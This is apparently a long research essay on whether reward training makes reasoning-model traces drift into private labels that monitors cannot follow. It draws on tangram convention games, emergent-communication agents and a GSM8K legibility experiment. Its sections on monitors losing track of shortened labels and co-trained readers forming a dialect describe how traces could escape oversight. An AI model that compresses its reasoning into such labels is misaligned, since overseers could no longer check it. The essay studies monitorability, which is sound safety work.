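But the game makes an outsider's job easier than in most other settings, because the outsider can see all the possible answers. A newcomer who hears "martini" can look through 12 figures for the one most like a glass, and will often find it. Without the pictures, the same person would think of a drink. A monitor reading a trace usually has no list of the things a word might mean, so these percentages probably overstate how well it would understand labels that had become equally private.

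## What the conversation experiments predict for a model that writes for itself

A model in outcome-based training has no conversation partner. It writes a trace, then uses that text to continue the trace and produce the answer. In the picture-matching game, it would be both the director, who describes a picture, and the matcher, who has to know what the description means. The other parts of the game have rough counterparts too.

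| In the game | In outcome-based training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The model, writing the trace | It learned to write from text meant for other people |
| Matcher | The same model, using what it has written | There is no second mind to misunderstand a word |
| The matcher's questions and choices | The reward for the final answer | One score covers the whole output |
| Memory of earlier rounds | The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | The model can't look up an earlier trace |
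| Overhearer | The monitor | It has no set of pictures to choose from |

If the convention account is right, training will shorten a model's references to recurring things into labels that work for the model but that a monitor has trouble following. This is more likely the better training meets the four conditions for shortening in the human experiments: recurring content, a reason to save words, feedback and a shared memory.

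### Recurring content and the cost of words

Training involves far more repetition than six rounds of tangrams. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million traces during training. But most things in a mathematics problem, such as a particular triangle, exist only in that problem. More general things recur across problems, such as ways of checking a result, the format of the answer, or the tests that submitted code must pass. A model could therefore keep using one label for the tests throughout training, but it can settle on a label for the triangle only within a single trace.

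The tangram studies never varied the effort needed to send a word. *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort* (Kanwal, Smith and colleagues, 2017) did, using 124 people and a tiny invented language. The language named two objects, "zopekil" and "zopudon", and either could also be called "zop". One object came up three times as often as the other. In the main version, pairs competed for a bonus that depended on both speed and accuracy, and the sender had to hold down the mouse while the letters appeared one by one, 1.2 seconds apart. Most pairs ended up using "zop" for the common object and the full name for the rare one.

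When names arrived instantly and only accuracy mattered, most people kept both long names. When only speed mattered and nobody was receiving the names, most used the short name "zop" for everything. This is direct evidence that people shorten names when long names slow them down, and keep names distinct when someone has to understand them. It doesn't show that people invent labels, because the experimenters supplied all three names.

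A length penalty puts pressure on a model to write less. A cap on output length can add some of the same pressure, because a trace that reaches the cap before giving an answer gets no reward. Sullivan and Koller, for example, cut their models off at 256 tokens.

### One score for a whole trace

After every description, directors in the online game saw which figure the matcher had picked. A model instead gets one score for an output that may run to thousands of tokens, and a right answer doesn't prove that every phrase in the trace helped. A misleading label should still appear more often in wrong outputs than in right ones, so scores over many samples give a little information about individual phrases.

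People who get no feedback don't seem to form labels. Hupet and Chantraine (1992), in *Changes in Repeated References*, had speakers describe the same things repeatedly with no partner present. Speakers who believed each description would go to a different person used more and more words. Those who believed the same person would receive them all used about the same number throughout, and neither group settled on labels. This result counts against the possibility, left open by the tape-recorder study, that repetition alone produces some shortening. It is also the best human evidence against expecting a model without a partner to form labels. But these speakers were addressing someone else and never learned whether a description had worked, whereas a model's training depends on whether its answers are right.

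In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins and colleagues raise another problem. If a learner simply repeats whatever succeeded, a long description that succeeds should stay long. Some earlier computer models of conversation avoided this problem by making speakers drop words at random. The problem also applies to outcome-based training, which makes successful text more probable.

A length penalty makes training favour the shorter of two correct outputs. Suppose a group contains only two outputs, both correct, one 60 tokens long and the other 17. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty per token, λ, is 0.01, their rewards are 0.40 and 0.83. The longer output scores below the average of 0.615, so training would make it less probable even though it succeeded. Without the penalty, both would earn 1 and training would favour neither. The shorter wording must first appear by chance, but it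 may well do so over enough outputs.

### Memory without recollection

A model starts each problem with only the question and its weights, whereas a matcher can remember earlier rounds. Earlier traces affect the model only through small changes to those weights. Using a label once changes them very little, so a label would have to succeed many times before its meaning lasted. After that, the model could both write the label and interpret it, because it uses the same weights for both.

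A bigger problem for the comparison is that a model writing for itself has no partner. Directors begin with long descriptions because they don't know what the matcher will understand. A model has no such reason to start with long descriptions, and is more like a person writing a private note. Models still begin training with full sentences, because they learned to write from text that people addressed to each other. If labels did form, the process would probably be more like a writer gradually leaving out explanations that only a stranger needs than like two partners reaching agreement.

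A model's habit of using ordinary language may be hard to change. In one simulation by Hawkins and colleagues, speakers began with only a slight expectation about which of two objects each word meant, 55% for one and 45% for the other, so a few successes could fix its meaning. A language model begins with firm expectations about nearly every common word. Sullivan and Koller also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. If ordinary wording can solve a problem, training will probably keep most of it.

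### A description needed five times

Suppose a model has to mention "the chance that the tests check only the format of the answer" five times in one trace, and each of those 12 words is one token. Writing the full description every time takes 60 tokens. If the model instead writes it once, attaches a one-token label and then uses the label four more times, it uses 12 + 1 + 4 = 17 tokens. If the weights already hold the label's meaning, the model can skip the definition and write the label five times, which takes 5 tokens.

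The first step saves 43 tokens and leaves a definition in the trace, so a monitor that reads from the beginning can still follow it. The second step removes the definition and saves only 12 more tokens. A model can therefore get nearly four-fifths of the total saving while keeping the trace readable to a careful outsider.

This changes if the description comes up only once per trace. Defining a label would then take 13 tokens, one more than writing the description, while a label whose meaning is stored in the weights would take 1. A length penalty therefore pushes towards undefined labels even for things that appear once in a trace, as long as they appear in many traces. The tests, the grader and the answer format fit that pattern, and a monitor looking for cheating would particularly need to understand references to them.

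The KL penalty affects the two steps differently. Suppose both wordings are equally likely to lead to a right answer, with λ at 0.01 and β at 0.04. By the formula from Clark and colleagues, saving 43 tokens then multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by about 47,000, while saving the next 12 multiplies them by only 20. If the starting model would use an undefined label in one trace in 10,000, that factor of 20 would raise the rate to about one in 500. Raising λ to 0.1 would increase the factor from 20 to about ten trillion.

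An undefined label is less likely than a defined one to lead to a right answer until the model's weights encode its meaning. Training on traces that define the label could put the meaning there. Each successful trace that pairs the label with its definition would strengthen the connection between them. Eventually, a trace that happened to omit the definition would succeed too and earn slightly more reward. This is a conjecture, and it can't work for the triangle, because a label for it would mean something different in the next problem.

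### Six predictions

If the convention account is right, the following should hold.

1. Recurring content shortens when length is costly. Under a length penalty, references to common things should shorten more than references to rare ones. In the game that Kanwal and colleagues ran, the average name for the common object got shorter over the trials, while the average for the rare object stayed about the same. Researchers should count tokens per mention, because total length can mislead. Hawkins and colleagues point out that speakers may use the words they save to convey more, and a model could likewise spend them on further reasoning.

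2. Distinctive words survive. What remains of a description should be the words that best separate the thing from others in the problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 1980 reanalysis by Carroll of Krauss and Weinheimer's transcripts. In three-quarters of them, the final label had been prominent in the early descriptions, often as the main noun. If models behave similarly, an investigator with earlier checkpoints could often trace a puzzling label back to a phrase that explains it. But even the most distinctive word usually disappeared in the online tangram game, so this can only be a tendency across many labels.

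3. Separate runs settle on different labels. Hawkins and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs with two objects and two words, and gave every speaker and listener the same starting beliefs. Which word came to mean which object depended on the choices that happened to succeed early. Training runs from the same starting model should diverge in the same way, and each should then keep the labels it has. They should differ least where English already has an obvious short name.

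4. Outsiders lose more than readers from the same run. A model from another run should understand a trace less well than a model from the run that produced it, and the gap should widen as training continues. This applies even to runs that share a starting model and training data, because their shared history ends where the labels begin. The readers need to be of similar general ability, since a stronger model may work out from context what a weaker one misses.

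5. Training that must satisfy outside readers lengthens traces. If part of the reward depends on whether another reader can follow the trace, the model should restore explanations, as directors do for a new partner. The reader has to remain an outsider, though. Hawkins and colleagues had 23 groups of four people play with each other in turn, and players' first descriptions for each new partner grew shorter as they learned what the group understood. A reader model that trained alongside the writer could learn its labels too, and the two would end up sharing a dialect that other monitors couldn't follow.

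6. Without a length cost, meanings may wander but text need not shorten. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained two neural networks that began with no language. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a string of symbols, and the reward depended only on whether the listener identified the input. Messages grew towards the maximum length, 30 symbols in the main experiments, and the commonest inputs got the longest ones. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker paid nothing for them. When the researchers penalised length, common inputs got shorter messages. The part about wandering meanings is hard to refute, because a run with no change of meaning would fit it too. But if references shortened steadily in a run with no length penalty and no tight cap on output, something other than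 the cost of words would have to explain it.

### Three rival explanations

Odd wording in a trace may be reused human shorthand rather than a new convention. Models' training data includes rough notes and chat messages in which people drop articles and abbreviate names, and a length penalty could make that style more common without creating new meanings. Traces would get shorter and keep their distinctive words, just as they would if conventions were forming.

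The two explanations differ on whether a label's meaning comes from existing human shorthand or develops during training. If the label is existing shorthand, the starting model should already be able to interpret it in the same context, and so should people used to reading such notes. A new convention would acquire its meaning partway through training, so the starting model would not be able to interpret it. Token counts also help tell the two apart. An abbreviation can take more tokens than the full word, because common words often have a token of their own. A model that kept using such abbreviations under a length penalty would more likely be copying human habits than saving tokens. Much of the evidence for reused shorthand comes from the traces of DeepSeek's open models.

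Wording might also drift at random, without any benefit. Sullivan and Koller stress that outcome-based training permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it, so a word's meaning might change simply because the reward doesn't keep it fixed. Separate runs would diverge and outsiders would struggle to understand them whether the cause was random drift or convention, so neither finding can distinguish the two. Researchers could test for the difference by training several runs from the same model with different length penalties. If conventions are forming, references to recurring things should shorten more in runs with higher penalties, and each label should become stable once it works. Random drift should produce longer wordings about as often as shorter ones, whatever the penalty, and should continue after a usable label has appeared.

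Finally, odd text may be residue that doesn't help the model reach its answer. Researchers can test this by editing a trace partway through and letting the model continue. If an odd label carries meaning, replacing it with its full definition should leave accuracy about the same, while replacing it with a label for something else should lower accuracy. If the label is residue, neither change should matter much. Deleting the label is a weaker test, because accuracy might fall only because the edited text is unlike what the model usually writes.

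Much of the argument over OpenAI's o3 is about whether its strange vocabulary serves any function in its reasoning. The answer may differ from word to word, since a single trace can contain a borrowed abbreviation, a common word with a new meaning and a loop that does nothing. Investigators therefore need to run these tests on particular words, and they can't assume that a result for one word applies to the rest of the trace.

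## Artificial agents and language models in the same games

Researchers can test these predictions more directly on machines than on people, because they can penalize each word, stop one player from learning, or pair a speaker with a copy of itself. The earliest of these experiments used agents that had no language.

### Codes invented from nothing

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) put simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and all the agents shared one reward. At every moment, an agent could stay silent or send one of 20 symbols that had no meaning at the start.

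The agents settled on symbols for the landmarks' colours, for actions such as "go to", and for each other. When a world had only one landmark or one possible action, they developed no symbol for it, because it did not need to be specified. An outsider who saw only the symbols could not have worked out what the agents had left out.

Besides giving the agents shared goals, Mordatch and Abbeel penalized each symbol sent and rewarded agents for reusing symbols that were already common and for predicting one another's goals. The experiment shows that this mixture of incentives can produce a code. It can't show how an existing language would change, because the agents started without one.

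### Fluent English with a private meaning

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, began with a speaker that knew some English. It had learned to caption cartoon scenes. In the game it saw two scenes and described one, and a listener had to pick the right one. Both earned a reward when the listener succeeded. In most versions the listener learned alongside the speaker, and the researchers then tested each speaker with that listener and with people. Random guessing would score 50%. On the harder pairs of scenes, the results were:

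| Speaker | Listener trained with it | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| No English at the start | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning only, no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner trained on the game, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Captioner trained on the game, with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioner frozen, training only picks among its captions | 83% | 86% |

Training on the game made the captioner more successful with its own listener but less successful with people. Lazaridou and colleagues divide this drift into three kinds. The first, structural drift, is a loss of grammar and fluency, which they measured using the probability a language model assigned to each message. Without the KL penalty, one message began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". The second, semantic drift, is a mismatch between the words and the picture, as when a speaker wrote "tree" for the ground.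 They measured it with a captioning model that took the picture as input.

Pragmatic drift is a gap between what a message means to the trained listener and what it means to a person. The researchers estimated it from the difference between the two listeners' scores. To see whether it could occur on its own, they limited a speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, people picked the right scene 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also adjusted how both players processed the pictures, the trained listener's score rose to 96% and people's scores fell to 88%.

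In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the listener still picked correctly. The two had apparently come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, perhaps that Mike has a yellow hat. The loss for human listeners was only four points, but a monitor would find this kind of drift hardest to notice, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

The KL penalty restored only part of the speaker's lost score with people. Freezing the captioner worked better, since the reward could then affect which sentence the speaker chose but not how it formed sentences. When the researchers instead used a fixed listener trained beforehand on human captions, the score with people for the speaker with the KL penalty rose from 69% to 75%.

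### How "punk" came to mean "child"

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) set up a translation game. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and another translated the English into German. The reward depended only on the German translation. The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

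One trained model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Nothing in its training data connected the two words, but its partner had learned to turn "punk" into the German word for child.

The new word was not usefully shorter than the old one, and messages grew longer because the first agent had no incentive to stop and kept repeating words, until Lee and colleagues capped messages at the length of the French sentence. This fits the prediction that, without a penalty on length, meanings may drift but text need not get shorter.

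To fix this, the researchers first added a reward for English that a language model scored as likely. This raised the English score to 21.6, but some words still changed meaning. They then added a reward for messages that matched the photograph the original sentence described. The English score reached 23.7, or 26.2 with a language model trained on captions, and the researchers found no more swaps like "punk". The German score also rose, to about 28, so the fix did not reduce performance in this game. It would be hard to apply to a reasoning trace, though, because a step in a proof usually has no picture to check it against.

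Another remedy, which needs no pictures, comes from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020). Lu, Singhal and colleagues copied the model, trained the copy briefly on the task, had the original imitate the copy's messages, and repeated the cycle. The idea is that brief imitation passes on regular habits of language more readily than odd ones. In the same translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. The cycle raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English intact.

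When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising, so imitation had protected the English only as long as the cycle continued. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the method also made models worse at predicting human-written text, and added training on such text to correct this.

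### Language models that understand but do not shorten

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, used a game with four similar pictures and six rounds to test five large language models that accept both text and pictures. None shortened its descriptions without prompting or further training, even though such models learn from a great deal of human conversation. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions in later rounds, and the other two mostly repeated themselves.

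GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages when told to, but kept introducing new words, so no stable label formed. They behaved like human speakers only after the prompt also told them to reuse their earlier words. Hua and Artzi point out that writing more words takes no extra effort for a model, so it has no inherent incentive to use fewer.

The models were better as listeners. Given descriptions from recorded human games, GPT-4 and Claude reached 100% accuracy by the last round, about the same as people. But the researchers had shown the pictures only once, with fixed labels, so a model could match each description to an earlier one without looking at the picture. When they reshuffled the pictures every turn, as in the human games, GPT-4 stayed at around 90%. When they gave it each description with no history, its accuracy fell from 87.5% on first-round descriptions to 83.8% on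 last-round ones. People who read the descriptions in isolation showed a similar, modest drop.

A more recent experiment partly changes this picture. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5 take turns describing ten tangrams to each other over five rounds. Their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%. They settled on stable descriptions, mostly lists of shapes and positions, and reused wording more consistently than human pairs did. But their descriptions shrank only from 58 words to 56, while those of human pairs went from 20 to 6.

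When a prompt asked for brief comparisons and ever shorter messages, GPT-5 pairs became as concise as people and remained highly accurate. This result may not hold for every model or game. Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zeng and others in which one partner gave all the descriptions, and pairs of models formed no conventions and became less accurate over the rounds.

People paired with GPT-5 were right only about 70% of the time by the last round, and the prompt for brevity narrowed the gap with human pairs but didn't close it. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because people and models tend to interpret the figures differently. The result isn't evidence of a private code, because these people were partners in the game, and nobody tested whether outsiders could follow what two copies of GPT-5 wrote to each other.

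### Teaching models to shorten

Conversation alone rarely makes models briefer, so two groups tried training. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used software to search 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentioned something at length and later referred to it more briefly. They built pairs of continuations from these examples and trained the model to make the preferred continuation in each pair more likely and the other less likely. In about 11,000 pairs, the preferred continuation used the short later phrase instead of repeating the long one. In another 10,000 or so, it used the full phrase at first mention, so that the model would not use a short label before its listener could understand it. The model also learned to write a special marker before anything it had already mentioned.

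The researchers then tested the models on a word game that was not part of the training, in which the speaker had to describe everyday objects without naming them. Over six rounds, Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama by 14%. The listener, another language model, became more accurate as the messages shrank. In most of its changes, Gemma dropped a phrase and kept the rest, as people did in the tangram games. People shortened their messages much more, to 17 characters, although this figure leaves out the 35% of participants who kept changing their wording, many apparently because they had misread the instructions.

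*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained models to shorten their descriptions without human examples of shortening. Two models played simulated games, and at each turn the speaker produced four descriptions of the same picture. Training favoured the shortest description that the listener understood over every description that was longer or had failed. A length penalty creates much the same preference between two correct answers.

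In later games with human listeners, the speaker trained for both success and brevity shortened its messages by 41% for photographs and 29% for tangrams, and people became more accurate and responded faster. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew by 7% during a game. One trained only for brevity wrote short messages, but a model listener's accuracy with them was close to chance. These results support the prediction that descriptions shorten when length is penalized and success still counts.

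These conventions remained readable to people. One likely reason is that Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker, so the listener could not adjust to odd uses of words. Another is that each label shortened a description the human listener had already seen in the same game. The speaker learned during training to shorten descriptions, but it did not learn the labels themselves. Because the researchers tested it on pictures it had not seen in training, their experiment could not reveal the undefined labels that would give a monitor the most trouble.

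### How a trace differs from a two-agent game

A reasoning model both writes and reads its own trace, so training changes the writer and the reader together, as it did the speaker and listener in the "Mike has a hat" experiment. Lazaridou and colleagues froze the reader, but developers can do this only by adding an outside model and making part of the reward depend on whether that model understands the trace.

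Other differences make drift less likely in a trace. A listener in a game usually learns about the target only from the message, so the reward depends heavily on the wording. A reasoning model can still read the question and may reach the right answer despite a useless or misleading phrase. Messages in a game are also short, perhaps a dozen words, so each word affects the reward more than a word in a long trace would.

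The agents that drifted most were also small. The captioning speaker had a vocabulary of 2,685 words and had learned its English only from captions, so its English was much less firmly established than a modern language model's. All of these games reward communication itself, whereas Sullivan and Koller looked for drift in single models rewarded for solving problems.

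## The same arithmetic problems learned by reward and by imitation

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller reported an experiment in which small language models learned the same school arithmetic problems in two ways. Some were rewarded for each correct answer, and others imitated worked solutions. For two of the three models, outside readers had more trouble following the traces from reward training. The paper also formally defines language drift and proves three theorems about it, but draws conclusions from them that go well beyond what the experiment tested.

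### A distance from human language

Take one question and every output a model could give, where an output is a trace followed by an answer. A person would write each output with some probability, P, and the model would write it with another, π (pi). Sullivan and Koller define the model's drift as:

drift = average over questions of Σ P(output) × ln(P(output) / π(output))

The sum, Σ, covers all possible outputs. The result is the KL divergence from human language to the model, measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A model that wrote exactly as people do would score 0. If the model gave everything people write half the probability it has in human language, it would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Nobody knows P, so nobody can calculate this number for a real model. The theorems use the definition, and the experiment uses a reading test instead.

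This definition averages over text people write, whereas the KL penalty averages over text the model writes, so a model scores badly here if it stops writing things that people would write. As a result, a model that writes mostly gibberish can count as closer to human language than one that writes good English. Suppose people split evenly between two good English traces, and a model writes one of them 99.9% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Its drift is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001), or about 2.76 nats. Suppose another model writes gibberish 90% of the time and otherwise matches people. Everything people write is a tenth as probable under that model as among people, so its drift is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

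Averaging over the model's text instead would reverse the ranking. The narrow model would score 0.69 and the gibberish model about 18, if people wrote that gibberish one time in a billion. The direction also matters when developers use the divergence as a penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that the trained model kept only one style of solution when the penalty was averaged over its own text, but kept several when it was averaged over the starting model's text, the direction Sullivan and Koller use.

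Reward training often narrows what a model writes. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied a number game in which the player must, for example, make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. Between steps 50 and 275 of one run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Anyone can read the remaining solutions, but losing the others still counts as drift under the definition if people would have used them too.

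### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller model a training run as a series of checkpoints. In their model, the expected reward never falls from one checkpoint to the next in reward training, and the fit to the examples never gets worse in imitation. They also assume that people, examples and trained models all give every possible output at least a tiny probability.

Under these assumptions, reward training allows unlimited drift. The proof pairs the trace that people would be least likely to write for each question with the best answer, then mixes this behaviour with the starting model's in ever larger proportions. The reward never falls, because the added answers are the best available. But every other trace becomes rarer, and because people do write those traces, drift grows without limit. The growth is slow. Drift has risen by about 4.6 nats when the starting model's behaviour makes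 up only 1% of the mixture, and by about 13.8 nats when it makes up one part in a million.

The proof would also work with an ordinary trace. A model that settled on one clear English explanation for each question would also drift without limit, because it would stop writing the other explanations that people give. The proof shows that a suitable series of checkpoints exists, but it doesn't show that GRPO or any other training method would follow it.

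Imitation, by contrast, can move a model only a limited distance from human language. The proof splits this distance into two parts. The first is the gap between human language and the examples, which training cannot change. The second depends on the gap between the examples and the model, which starts finite and does not grow during training.

The theorem's limit is finite but can still be enormous. It increases with the largest ratio between how often people write some output and how often the examples contain it, and that ratio could be astronomical for outputs hundreds of tokens long. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of examples, whereas real training uses a fixed set that a model can memorise. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that an imitation run can drift further than a reward run on the same task.

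The paper's third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can reach. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that never does has infinite drift. Mixing a little of this model's behaviour into the best model under the cap would earn more reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap.

Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces they would but gets it right 99.99% of the time. Its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001), or about 0.6 nats, all because it is more accurate than people. With drift capped at that level, the model would miss only one answer in 10,000. Sullivan and Koller point out that the theorem gives no estimate of how much reward a model would lose under a particular cap on a real task.

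They also concede that the theorem can hold when the distribution of traces doesn't change, as in this example, but they still count a changed link between trace and answer as language drift. They argue that if a model wrote people's usual trace for a problem most people get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would have to be reading the trace in a new way. But the model might instead have ignored a bad step or corrected it without writing the correction down. The trace would then be unfaithful, even though its words kept their usual meaning.

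The theorem therefore gives little support to the paper's suggestion that developers cannot make frontier models' traces easier to monitor without losing performance. The paper has no experiment on this point, though it cites the accuracy DeepSeek lost when it rewarded traces for staying in one language. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured such a loss of accuracy directly by training models from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic. Rewarding only correct answers gave the highest accuracy but made the written solutions hard for people to check under time pressure. When the reward also depended on convincing a smaller model that the solution was correct, people could check the work more easily, but accuracy was lower. The accuracy gap narrowed in later rounds of training. This is evidence of a trade-off for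 one training method, and another method might have a smaller one.

### Drift as a by-product of new skills

The theorems cover only what could happen, so Sullivan and Koller also offer a hypothesis about when drift does happen. It starts from a finding that seems to contradict them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, both by reward and by imitation. Reward training preserved more of the model's old abilities, and they explain this by its moving the model less far from its starting point. A model in reward training learns from its own outputs, so each step mainly makes some of what it already writes more frequent. Imitation can pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written.

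Shenfeld and colleagues find in *RL's Razor* that imitation can move a model arbitrarily far, while Sullivan and Koller prove that the distance is limited under imitation but not under reward training. The two results are compatible because Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance from the starting model, while Sullivan and Koller measure it from human language. Imitating human solutions can move a model far from its starting point while bringing it closer to human language.

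The hypothesis is that if the starting model can already solve a task, reward training will mostly make its existing solutions more common without changing the language. Sullivan and Koller call this behaviour sharpening. If the model can't solve the task, training has to find new behaviour, and the reward doesn't favour ordinary words, so drift would be a side effect of learning something new.

The convention account predicts that, under a length penalty, references should keep shortening even after the model has mastered the task, because a shorter correct output still earns more reward. If novelty is the cause, drift should slow once the model has learned the new skill. Sullivan and Koller tested only selected checkpoints from each run, so their results can't show which pattern the drift follows.

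### Thirty runs on school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, a collection of word problems with written solutions, and three base models: Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Google's Gemma 3 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. They chose weak models so that an easy task, with human solutions to imitate, could stand in for a novel one.

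They trained each model five times by each method, changing only the random seed, for a total of 30 runs. The reward runs used a variant of GRPO with 64 or 128 outputs per question, because the models rarely got an answer right at first. For each run, they then chose the checkpoint that scored best on 128 problems kept out of training.

The base models did not stop after answering. They made up another question, answered that too, and carried on until they ran out of tokens. Since the reward depended on the last answer, a model could fail despite having solved the problem. Sullivan and Koller therefore also counted how often an earlier, first answer had been right:

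| Accuracy | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Before training, first of several answers | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| After reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |

The two figures before training don't overlap, so Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems. About 41 of the 59 points it gained from reward training could come just from learning to stop. The same calculation gives 6 of Llama's 21 points and 2 of Gemma's 11. Sullivan and Koller conclude that Qwen mostly sharpened an existing skill, while Llama and Gemma had to find new behaviour.

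A model's first answer is a rough guide to what it can already do. A stricter test gives the model many attempts at each problem and counts the problems it solves at least once. Llama might get a problem wrong on its first try but solve it once in 30, and reward training could then succeed just by making that rare solution common. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran the stricter test on their own 1-billion-parameter model. Reward training applied directly to the base model raised both its single-attempt accuracy and the share of GSM8K problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. When imitation came first, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced the share solved in 32 attempts. Their result makes it more plausible that Llama and Gemma learned something new, but nobody has run the stricter test on those two models.

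### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. They gave each piece to three small instruction-tuned models, without the question, and asked them what final answer it was leading to. A guess scored a point if it matched the trace's final answer, so a wrong solution could still be perfectly legible.

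For each cut-off point, the researchers subtracted the readers' average score on imitation traces from their score on reward traces. They then summarised the ten differences as the area under a curve. A negative number means that reward training made the traces harder to follow.

| Difference in legibility, reward minus imitation | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
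| Outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same kind, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same kind, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The signs of these areas and the order of the models are more informative than the sizes of the areas. The areas are not percentage points, so −0.24 does not mean that readers guessed 24% fewer answers.

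Imitation made Llama and Gemma more accurate than reward training did, and a more accurate model might write clearer solutions. To control for this, the researchers also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, shown in the matched-accuracy rows. For Llama and Gemma, they used the checkpoint from each imitation run whose accuracy was closest to that of the reward run with the same seed. For Qwen, which was more accurate after reward training, they chose reward checkpoints to match imitation. With outside readers, the differences for Llama and Gemma were slightly larger after matching, so the gap in accuracy does not explain them.

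Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used their traces. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell by roughly 0.6 for Llama's reward runs, 0.4 for Gemma's and 0.9 for Qwen's. The content of the traces therefore mattered, though this doesn't show that any particular odd phrase did. The imitation checkpoints used for Gemma's matched comparison were an exception in a related test. Their answers did not reliably become more probable as they received more of the trace, which makes Gemma's matched result less secure than Llama's.

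The traces are less strange than the word "drift" might suggest. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. Llama trained by imitation subtracted $30 and gave the cost as $70. Llama trained by reward wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount, and gave the cost of the grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller think "the cost of the dog" had changed meaning and now referred to the grooming. The phrase could equally be an ordinary mix-up by a small model that gets most problems wrong. To rule that out, they would need to show that the model regularly used the phrase this way in the same run.

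Imitation did not guarantee sense either. After imitation, Gemma worked out one answer about cars in a traffic jam by writing "15 - 15 = 5". (The answer, 5, was correct.)

A clearly worded trace can also score low on the reading test. For a problem about buying shoes for three children, Llama wrote two short lines of arithmetic after imitation training. After reward training, it restated the question at length before doing the same calculation. A reader who sees the first half of a padded trace may get little useful information from it, even if every word has its normal meaning. A trace that leaves out a number from the question also scores lower, because the test's readers cannot look the number up, although a real monitor usually could.

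The test is adapted from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), who gave weak models increasingly long portions of traces from 12 stronger models. The most accurate of the 12, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked near the bottom for legibility, although its traces were fairly concise and contained little repetition. Roytburg and colleagues checked that differences in length, or in how early the answer appeared, did not explain their rankings, but Sullivan and Koller do not report either check.

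The choice of readers may matter too. One was OLMo 2 1B Instruct, from the research institute Ai2. Its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* (2025), lists GSM8K among the tasks it was designed to do well on. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that larger versions were trained by reward on GSM8K's training problems. A reader that knows the usual problems and solutions may complete traces in that style more easily, which would favour the models that imitated those solutions. But OLMo was only one of three readers, and Qwen's reward traces were at no such disadvantage.

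### What Qwen's result rules out

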